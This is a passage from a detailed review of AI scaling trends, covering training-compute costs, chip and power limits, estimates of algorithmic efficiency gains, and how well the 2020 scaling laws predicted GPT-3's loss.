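In the last row, June 2026 is 54 months after the end of 2021, enough time for almost 16 doublings, or growth of about 60,000 times.

Cheaper hardware hardly changes the date when the cost of the trendline model passes US GDP. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every four years, the date moves from June to November 2026, and if it doubles every two years, to May 2027. The delay is short because even at the faster rate, the model's cost still doubles about every four months. For the same reason, if the starting price of $450 were ten times too high, the date would change by only eleven months.

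Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. They were right, and wise to hedge, because the trend had probably broken about four years before they wrote. Their forecast of what would follow was much less accurate. They expected compute to keep growing, but thought progress would depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. They even suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had shifted from training bigger models to adapting GPT-3 for products. GPT-4 came out fourteen months later, with about 65 times GPT-3's compute.

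The argument showed that compute could not keep growing 11.5-fold a year, but it did little to show whether compute could grow four- or fivefold a year. At the 2.4-fold yearly cost growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the cost of a training run would not pass US GDP until the late 2030s. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but it left room for many years of scaling. Lohn and Musser's own figures also left room for growth. They estimated that training a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would cost about $200 million and take 450,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice the compute used to train GPT-4.

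The slower cost trend has held up reasonably well. Extended to July 2025, it gives about $310 million for the most expensive run. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is $490 million, though the two figures may have been calculated differently. Cottier and colleagues expected the first billion-dollar run by about the start of 2027. They also cited Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, but no public estimate supports his forecast.

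### Chip supply and traffic jams

After money, the second of the three limits that Lohn and Musser described was the number of chips in existence. From shipments in the second quarter of 2021, they calculated that Nvidia sold about 75 million graphics processors a year. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so they assumed that 37% of its chips, or 28 million, went to data centres, and rounded up to 35 million a year to include other manufacturers. By December 2025, a single model on the trendline would need all of these chips, across every data centre, for three years.

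The chip count was certainly too high, because data-centre chips cost far more than gaming chips and so make up a smaller share of units than of revenue. Lohn and Musser acknowledged this and noted that a tenfold error would move the date by only a year. The calculation works as an argument against the 3.4-month rate, but it was far off as a guide to what would limit real training runs. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. If all of them could have worked together, they would have finished Grok 4's training, estimated at 246 million H100-hours, in about twelve hours.

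The third limit is the difficulty of making many processors work together. A large model does not fit on one processor, so developers divide it up. Nvidia and Microsoft's 2021 language model, Megatron-Turing, ran on 4,480 processors. Each copy of the model took up 280 of them, with its layers divided among 35 servers and each layer split across eight processors. The processors constantly pass results to one another, and as their number grows, they can spend more time waiting. Lohn and Musser called this "arguably the main impediment" to further scaling and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could go much further.

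Developers were able to train on many more chips at once. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, traces the growth from 800 processors for a Google system in 2016 to 16,384 H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would require more than 110,000 H100s if training took three months. Coordinating so many chips is a serious engineering problem and may well have slowed growth, but developers still came to use more than twenty times as many processors as Megatron-Turing did, and each processor was faster.

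### Did demand for the largest models fade?

By December 2023, the break in the trend was measurable. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) examined models that had used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. He found that a line with a kink fitted the data far better than a straight one, even after a penalty for the extra flexibility. He suggested that growth slowed because developers and users were losing interest in ever-larger models.

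Lohn argued partly from diminishing returns. He converted OpenAI's published results on a set of programming problems into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million. A $10 million model would solve a problem on about 64% of attempts, a $100 million model on 74%, a billion-dollar model on around 80% and a trillion-dollar model on 91%. But a success rate cannot rise above 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, however useful the model becomes. A system that used GPT-4 in a cleverer way had already set a record of 94.4% on the full set of problems.

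He also looked at downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository of AI models. The two most popular language models in July 2023 had 110 million and 561 million parameters, around a thousandth the size of the largest models. The smallest version of Meta's LLaMA was downloaded 25 times as often as the 65-billion-parameter version. But as Lohn acknowledged, companies don't put their best proprietary models on Hugging Face, so people who wanted the most capable system used it elsewhere and often paid for it. Downloads are therefore a much better measure of what developers can run on their own hardware than of demand for the most capable models.

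The remaining evidence was OpenAI's release schedule. The gap between successive GPT models grew from about 250 days before GPT-2 to 500 before GPT-3 and 1,000 before GPT-4. If it had doubled again, GPT-5 would have arrived in September 2028. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after about 880 days, but apparently trained it with less compute than its predecessor.

Lohn wrote that companies appeared "more reluctant to increase their spending", and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* concluded that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Lohn had measured the slowdown correctly but underestimated companies' willingness to scale up. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 by the end of 2025.

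### Why did growth slow around 2018?

Compute growth could have slowed even if developers hadn't run out of money or chips. Epoch AI suggests that from 2010 to 2018 there was a *compute overhang*, meaning that experiments were small compared with what the available hardware could do. Once researchers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain.

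Chip counts are consistent with this explanation. AlexNet used two graphics cards in 2012 and Google's system used 800 processors in 2016, so the count grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year, compared with 1.7 a year since 2018. Two hand-picked systems are weak evidence, but they show how much room there was to grow at the start. A company can go from two cards to a few hundred mostly by using more of its existing machines, but to go from a few hundred to 100,000 it has to construct a building.

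Epoch AI says it is not confident in the explanation and lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown. The low price of compute is another reason for doubt. At the TPU price that Lohn and Musser used, 10^22 FLOP cost only about $50,000, or perhaps $150,000 at realistic chip speeds. A university laboratory might have struggled to afford that in 2018, but Google would not have. Any barrier at this level probably had more to do with engineering, or with persuading managers that a bigger run was worthwhile, than with the price of compute.

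### What could slow growth next?

Money is a more serious limit now than it was when Carey wrote. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Brockman, now its president, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

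Less than half of this money goes into the largest training run, since it also pays for serving customers and for experiments. Even within research and development, final training runs take up only a minority of compute spending, according to a March 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Company budgets can therefore keep growing three- or fourfold a year while the compute record for a single run stays the same.

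Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share. If they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the industry as a whole, they reach about 80% within five years. After that, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Carey made essentially the same argument, but he started from spending 2,000 times below his ceiling for a private company, while $1 trillion is only about 30 times below US GDP.

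Chips are already scarce. Epoch AI found that the bottleneck in production in 2025 was high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one component, rather than the processors themselves. The price of an hour on a graphics processor rose by about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI links to the two companies' rush for capacity. Lohn and Musser had correctly warned four years earlier that the price of computation might rise if demand outran supply. Supply is still growing quickly, though. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

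There is less evidence so far that electricity is slowing developers down. It made up only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, but they warned that securing enough could still become a bottleneck, because regulation and logistics can delay a power supply that a developer could easily afford. OpenAI expects its power capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold growth in 2024 and 2025.

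Data centre construction and the length of training runs could affect compute growth sooner. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. Training runs have also lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Together, these rates multiply to 4.6 times a year, in line with the recent growth of training compute.

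Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way. Beyond a certain length, a developer would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Compute for the largest runs would then grow only about as fast as the biggest data centres, roughly 3.3 times a year, unless developers build data centres faster or spread single runs across several sites.

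## Did algorithms keep improving at the rate measured in 2020?

The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has probably halved more often than every 16 months, the halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers. Most later estimates of the halving time for large language models are between two months and a year. But these estimates are for a different task, usually at a much larger scale, and some of the improvement they measure comes from better training data.

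### Retraining image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained open-source versions of popular later designs from scratch and counted the operations each one took to reach that score, much as OpenAI had counted AlexNet's operations in 2018.

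EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less compute to train than AlexNet because it took four passes through the data instead of 90, and each pass needed half as many operations. Among earlier designs, GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet in 2014, and a version of ShuffleNet needed 25 times less in 2018. The 44-fold reduction amounts to about five and a half halvings, or one every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training run 11 times cheaper over the period.

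The total gain is sensitive to details of the training procedure. Training usually adjusts the network by smaller and smaller amounts. The standard settings cut the adjustments tenfold at pass 31, and many designs matched AlexNet on exactly that pass. Hernandez and Brown smoothed out this drop, which often made a design look two to four times more efficient while barely affecting its final accuracy. AlexNet's own training also ran longer than necessary. It had almost reached its final score by pass 62, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. The halving time is less sensitive than the total. A 30-fold gain gives about 18 months, and even half the published gain gives about 20.

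Hernandez and Brown expected their figure to be too low. Designers had tuned the newer networks for high final accuracy, so those networks were less efficient at reaching an easy target than they could have been. The figure also left out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. However, part of the measured gain came from using a network of a suitable size. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a 2015 design, to fit the easier target, the compute it needed fell by a factor of 2.1.

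As a check, "Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" repeated the measurement at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9%. The compute needed to reach it had fallen tenfold in about four years, a halving every 17 months. This supports the paper's main estimate, although both comparisons end with a version of EfficientNet and so are not fully independent.

### Translation, Go and Dota 2

Outside image recognition, Hernandez and Brown could only compare pairs of systems. The Transformer surpassed a 2014 English-to-French translation system three years later with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months. Compared with Google's 2016 translation system, it used nine times less compute after one year, a halving every four months. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level at Go with eight times less compute, also within a year. OpenAI retrained its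 program for the video game Dota 2 and beat the original version two months later with a fifth of the compute, a halving every 25 days.

A halving every 25 days would be a 25,000-fold gain in a year, so it is clearly not a lasting trend. In both games, a single laboratory was improving its own recent system, and the first version of a difficult project usually leaves plenty to improve. Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing these rates with those for a whole research field. They also noted that Go would need only another threefold gain over the next five years to overtake image recognition.

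The translation result was the more useful hint about language models. Its 61-fold gain in three years is almost fourfold a year, close to several later estimates. But because the comparison ends with the Transformer, the field's biggest invention of the decade, it exaggerates the long-run pace.

### A second estimate for vision

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results to fit a formula relating an image classifier's accuracy to its compute, data and date. If a newer network does better than an older one with the same compute and data, they attribute the difference to algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The 2020 estimate of 16 months is well inside that interval, so the two results don't really conflict.

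They offered two explanations for their faster rate, neither fully convincing. One was that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which early designs could reach with only a little more compute, so measured algorithmic progress is smaller. In their own calculations, the choice of target has a strong effect only at the highest accuracies. For a target of 60% accuracy with one guess per image, slightly below AlexNet's level, compute requirements halved every 7.7 months. At 84% they halved every 5.4 months, and at 88%, close to the best results of the time, every 0.67 months. Because the halving time is under eight months even near AlexNet's level, the easy target can't explain much of the difference from the 16 months measured in 2020.

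The other explanation, that Hernandez and Brown gave old designs an unfair advantage by running them on modern software libraries, is probably wrong. A faster library finishes the same operations sooner without reducing their number. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and Erdil and Besiroglu mostly estimated compute from operations too. Much of the difference may be noise.

### The same approach for language models

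In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this approach to text. They collected more than 400 models with published scores on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank, and had enough information to use 231 of them. Their formula extends the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

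Effective parameters are the actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year, and effective data works the same way. If newer models reach a lower loss than their size and data would suggest, the fit assigns the difference to these growing factors. Because training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the two growth rates add up, and the doubling times *T* combine as follows:

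1 / *T*(compute) = 1 / *T*(parameters) + 1 / *T*(data)

The published coefficients imply that effective parameters doubled every 11.8 years and effective data every 9.2 months, which together imply that effective compute doubled every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. These figures are usually rounded to eight months, with a range of 5 to 14.

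So nearly all of the measured progress appears as better use of data. The split is unreliable, since neither growth rate differs significantly from zero on its own. But it points to a weakness in Ho and colleagues' formula. As they acknowledge, it can't distinguish between an algorithm that learns more from the same text and a developer who has found better text.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested about 90 versions of its formula. Pooling the ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months for the compute needed to reach a given performance. The interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months, was much wider than that of the paper's main estimate and includes the 16 months measured in 2020. The paper also used a simpler method, closer to that of Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much compute later models needed to match a particular older one. The halving time varied by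 a factor of 2.5 depending on the model to be matched, from 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 for DeepMind's Gopher to 14.9 for Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

### From 300-fold to 22,000-fold

A difference between eight and 16 months sounds moderate, but compounding makes it enormous. From 2012 to 2023, the older rate gives:

132 months ÷ 16 = 8.25 halvings, or a gain of about 300-fold

The 16-month halving time is usually compared with a 22,000-fold gain, which Ho and colleagues obtained by extending their rate over 2014 to 2023. Later work often attaches that gain to 2012 to 2023 instead. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a 16-month halving time gives a gain of only 108-fold. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, it gives about 300-fold, while an eight-month halving time gives about 93,000-fold. Over the same years, the faster rate therefore gives 200 to 300 times the gain of the slower one.

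The 22,000-fold gain was extrapolated rather than observed. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and said their dataset contained no direct example of a gain even half that large. Because their uncertainty compounds, the ends of their main interval correspond to gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold over nine years. The lower figure is less than twice the gain given by the 16-month rate.

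Parker Whitfill raised a more basic objection in 2025. The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is false. If groups with small budgets compensate with better methods, the fit underestimates how much compute helps and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the richest laboratories have the best methods, both errors are reversed.

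Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. He wrote that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his paper had estimated. Taken literally, that would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years. The size of the correction is unsettled, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as roughly a factor of ten in estimated progress. If that refers to the total gain, the halving time would be just under ten months.

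### Which inventions produced the gain?

If training became thousands of times more efficient, the inventions responsible should be identifiable. Researchers usually measure an invention's contribution by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which compute would have to grow to provide the same benefit without it. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of two. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 7.2 for the Transformer, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. They thought this was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

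Gundlach and colleagues tested the main inventions by running *ablations* on a small modern Transformer. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network then needed. The components included the methods for encoding word order and rescaling the network's internal values, and the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Most of the modern versions reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The schedule for shrinking the adjustments made almost no difference, although it had a large effect in Hernandez and Brown's measurement.

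The separate gains also didn't multiply. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold saving over an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer. Multiplying their individual gains would have predicted 21.7. A likely reason is that some components do partly the same job. For example, if two changes both keep training stable, the second has less instability left to fix.

Gundlach and colleagues then added rough estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested. These were a factor of two for *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token, up to three for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens:

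7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That is still a factor of 290 below 22,000. They say the gap arises because the ablations used a very small network and the most important inventions save more as compute grows.

To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. In each case the loss, minus a constant for the part that no model can remove, fell as a power of compute. Suppose that part of the loss is proportional to 1/*C*^*p* for LSTMs and 1/*C*^*q* for Transformers, where *C* is compute. The compute-equivalent gain of the Transformer, measured against an LSTM trained with compute *C*, is then proportional to:

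*C*^(1 − *p*/*q*)

The gain grows with scale if the Transformer's loss falls more steeply, because *q* is then larger than *p*. If the two powers are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's loss did fall more steeply. It was 7.9 times more efficient at an adjusted loss of 3.4 and 29 times more efficient at 2.5, which takes more compute to reach. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with one stripped of most of its later refinements. The two improved at almost the same rate, so those refinements seem to give roughly the same efficiency gain at every scale.

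Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold for the Transformer over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues call this slightly larger than earlier estimates and cite a 60-fold gain from Ho and colleagues, but the closest figure in that paper is a 61-fold gain in translation, quoted from Hernandez and Brown. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold, about a tenth of the 77-fold figure. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues (2025) put the gain at 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP and also suspected that it grew with scale. They found savings of only about 1.7-fold from specific later refinements.

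For 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolation gives the following:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from the 2022 revision of how to divide compute between model size and data
- 2.6-fold from everything else

The total is about 3,360-fold, and the first two items make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Better data, better tokenization or many small inventions might explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and 22,000.

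### How far can the small experiments stretch?

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs in the paper's earlier version used less than 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 estimate requires extending the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated gain. Over that distance, the gain increases 100-fold if it grows with compute as *C*^0.4, but only 32-fold if it grows as *C*^0.3. In the earlier version, extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. The higher compute level explains part of the difference from the later figure of 3,360, but the later figure is clearly imprecise.

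When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two largest contributors still accounted for most of the gain. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might look better with more careful tuning, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Similarly, experts long thought that a simple optimizer was much worse than the usual one for Transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap.

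The broad finding is more credible than the 3,360-fold total. The gains are modest at small scale, where no extrapolation is necessary, and the Transformer's advantage grows with compute across the range the researchers tested. It is unknown whether the advantage keeps growing at the same rate over another five orders of magnitude of compute. If it does, the total is too low for frontier models, because the paper follows the trend for notable models as a whole, and GPT-4 used over a thousand times more compute than the paper assumes for 2023.

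### Why progress can be slow and fast at once

Suppose someone invents a lorry that uses more fuel than a van to deliver one parcel, but far less per parcel to deliver a thousand. The fuel it saves depends on the size of the load, so a company that gradually takes on larger loads will use less fuel per parcel every year, even if nobody invents anything else.

Language models may have followed a similar pattern. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved only about 20-fold from 2012 to 2023, so the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 30 months. At the compute levels of 2023, they estimate that the same inventions improved efficiency 3,360-fold, a halving every 11 months. Both rates can be right because the gain from these inventions depends on how much compute is used.

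Training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took only about 5 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012 and, after a 44-fold reduction, about 10^16 in 2019. Inventions that help mainly in large training runs would hardly show up in a measurement at this scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite some evidence that vision has such inventions, from an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy modernized a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. A miniature Transformer performed poorly with the same compute as the original network, although large Transformers do very well on images. But Hernandez and Brown's results were nearly identical at two levels of accuracy, which suggests that the benefit of new inventions depended only weakly on scale over the range they covered.

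Hernandez and Brown saw another reason to expect faster progress at the frontier. When a system does something for the first time, a fair measure of its improvement is how much compute older methods would have needed to do the same, which can be an enormous amount. They guessed that an earlier game-playing method, simply made larger, might have needed a thousand times more compute to reach AlphaGo's level. Their own measurement started with AlexNet's success, so it left out the progress that had made AlexNet possible. Erdil and Besiroglu's result for 88% accuracy is an extreme case. The compute needed halved every 0.67 months, a gain of about 250,000-fold a year, mainly because older designs did so badly at that level.

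The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year but invents nothing new. The developer's efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A statement that algorithms improve threefold a year is therefore incomplete without the older method and the amount of compute.

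### The rate in 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates are mostly faster than that of Ho and colleagues, but they disagree widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability score. The score rises by an amount *k* each time compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and by an amount Δ*b* each year at fixed compute. The yearly gain in efficiency is then *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*). With values based on Meta's first LLaMA models, this gives:

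*e*^(0.30/0.18) ≈ 5.3

The paper rounds this to fivefold a year, with an interval of 2 to 10. Values based on LLaMA 2 give fourfold, with an interval of 1 to 10. Estimates that track the best algorithms instead of the most capable models are eightfold and fourfold. All four estimates assume the gain is the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The estimate comes from a line fitted to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that capability with less training compute than any earlier model.

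This *catch-up progress* is how quickly others can use less compute to reproduce what a compute-intensive model has already done, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called *distillation*, and the small model's compute figure excludes the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using 3% of the compute. The estimate also depends on a few unusual models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author accepted that several of the steepest lines started from a single point, xAI's Grok 3, and preferred the median for that reason. He or she also accepted that missing compute figures for proprietary models were a weakness, but expected them to make the estimate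 too low.

Ho's February 2026 review found estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess for all forms of training together was about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He suggested that this guess might vary from day to day. One of his more concrete examples compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025 that used about the same training compute. The newer model did much better on a broad multiple-choice exam, which corresponds to algorithmic progress of two- to fivefold a year.

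| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Published image classifiers | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at 10^16 FLOP | 1.3× | 30 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models at 2023 compute levels, extrapolated | 2.1× | 11 months |
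| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined capability score | 4–8× | 4–6 months |
| MIRI | Cheapest model yet at a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–3 months |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× | 3.6 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months: the study by Ho and colleagues, a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, and a separate analysis by Gundlach and colleagues. Ho and colleagues measured training compute, while Gundlach and colleagues worked from falling prices after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Because the two studies measured different things, one rate could be right and the other wrong, even though the figures are similar.

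### Better algorithms or better data?

Ho himself doubts that algorithms could explain a tenfold efficiency gain every year. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times more efficient. The two models' designs are not different enough to make this plausible.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes most algorithmic progress to better training text. Developers replaced raw web pages with filtered and partly artificial text aimed at the skills that people test. He suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3, a much newer model, at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. Nobody tests for that, so measurements of progress would miss the loss. If he is right, part of the measured gain comes from training models more narrowly on the skills being tested.

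Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better models and better data by experiment. They compared GPT-2's training recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. They also compared a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, with a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. The change in data made the bigger difference. A naive reading of this result, according to Patel and Han, is that better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

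Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Growing returns to scale can't be the whole explanation either. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. He thinks both explanations matter but isn't sure that they add up to the measured total.

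Most of these estimates also miss much of what developers do after the main training run. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its research, includes an August 2025 finding that training models to reason at length improved them as much as the Transformer did, at least on some tests. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work for a gain equivalent to ten times more training compute, though such models cost much more to run.

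### Where the 16-month figure applies

The 16-month figure was a sound measurement for image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy between 2012 and 2019. Plausible corrections change it by a few months, and the method is easy to repeat. In 2020, OpenAI announced that it would publicly track efficiency records in image recognition and translation. None of the later studies above retrained classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy, so they can't show whether that trend continued after 2019.

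The figure was a poor guide to the largest language models, and Hernandez and Brown used it to estimate how much effective compute had grown for the largest experiments. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 to get 7.5 million-fold. This calculation is safe only if algorithms help equally at every scale and on every task, because the efficiency gain was measured on a small image classifier.

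Hernandez and Brown called the calculation speculative and argued that 25-fold was probably too low for the most advanced systems. Later estimates for language models also suggest that it was too low. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, the gain over the same six years is about 500-fold, or 20 times the figure they used.

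## Did larger models improve as the 2020 scaling laws predicted?

Loss fell almost as the 2020 scaling laws predicted. The formula relating loss to compute predicted GPT-3's loss to within about 3%, and a later formula of the same kind forecast GPT-4's loss. Abilities were much harder to forecast. Average scores rose as loss fell, but some skills were almost absent from every small model and then appeared quickly in larger ones, and a few got worse as models grew before improving.

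### One formula for each bottleneck

Kaplan and colleagues measured how loss changed when a model was limited only by its number of parameters (*N*), the amount of training text in tokens (*D*) or the training compute in petaflop/s-days (*C*). In each case, loss followed a *power law*, meaning that multiplying the quantity by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage.

| Bottleneck | Loss | Range of the experiments | Effect of a tenfold increase |
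|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | 16% lower |
| Text | (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 20% lower |
| Compute | (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050 | About eight orders of magnitude | 11% lower |

The parameter count leaves out parameters that only encode vocabulary and word positions, because the trend was cleaner without them. The compute formula assumes that developers choose the best model size for their compute budget and have plenty of text. It also corrects for *batch size*, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters, because large batches waste some compute.

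The last column follows from the exponents. For ten times the compute:

10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89, or a loss about 11% lower

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the remaining loss, so a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.050) = 2^20).

Because the exponent is so small, a forecast of loss can look better than it is. Overestimating compute by 50% changes the predicted loss by only 2%, so a 2% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 50% in compute.

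### The test on GPT-3

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test these laws. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the power law held over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations from the predicted curve.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) lists a compute formula for language with a slightly different constant (3.47 × 10^8) and exponent (0.048). This formula was fitted to the GPT-3 results, so it can show that the trend stayed straight, but it can't count as a forecast of those results.

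Kaplan and colleagues' formula can. They had published it four months before the GPT-3 paper, and their largest model had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the two formulas give:

- Published beforehand: (3.1 × 10^8 / 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 1.76
- Fitted afterwards: (3.47 × 10^8 / 3,640)^0.048 ≈ 1.73

Correcting GPT-3's compute for batch size raises the first figure to about 1.78, so the forecast was 2 to 3% too high. This gap is small compared with the 21% fall in loss that the formula implied over two orders of magnitude of compute. It may not reflect an error in the formula, because OpenAI had changed the training text and doubled the length of the passages that the model read. Henighan and colleagues estimated that these changes could shift the loss by up to about 2%.

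The result also depended on the choice of formula. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a second formula to their raw compute figures, without the batch-size correction, and it gives a loss of 1.61 for GPT-3, which is 7% too low. They had said in advance that the corrected trend should be used for extrapolation.

### Loss that no model can remove

If a text records fair coin flips, the best any model can do is give heads and tails a probability of one half each, so its loss can't fall below 0.69 per flip. Ordinary writing is more predictable, but writers still have choices, so the lowest possible loss on it is also above zero. Researchers call this minimum the *irreducible loss* and the rest of a model's loss the *reducible loss*.

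Kaplan and colleagues' formulas have no floor, so they have to fail before the loss reaches zero. Henighan and colleagues added the floor as a constant and found that the new formula fitted models of images, video and mathematics problems very well:

loss = irreducible loss + (constant / *C*)^exponent

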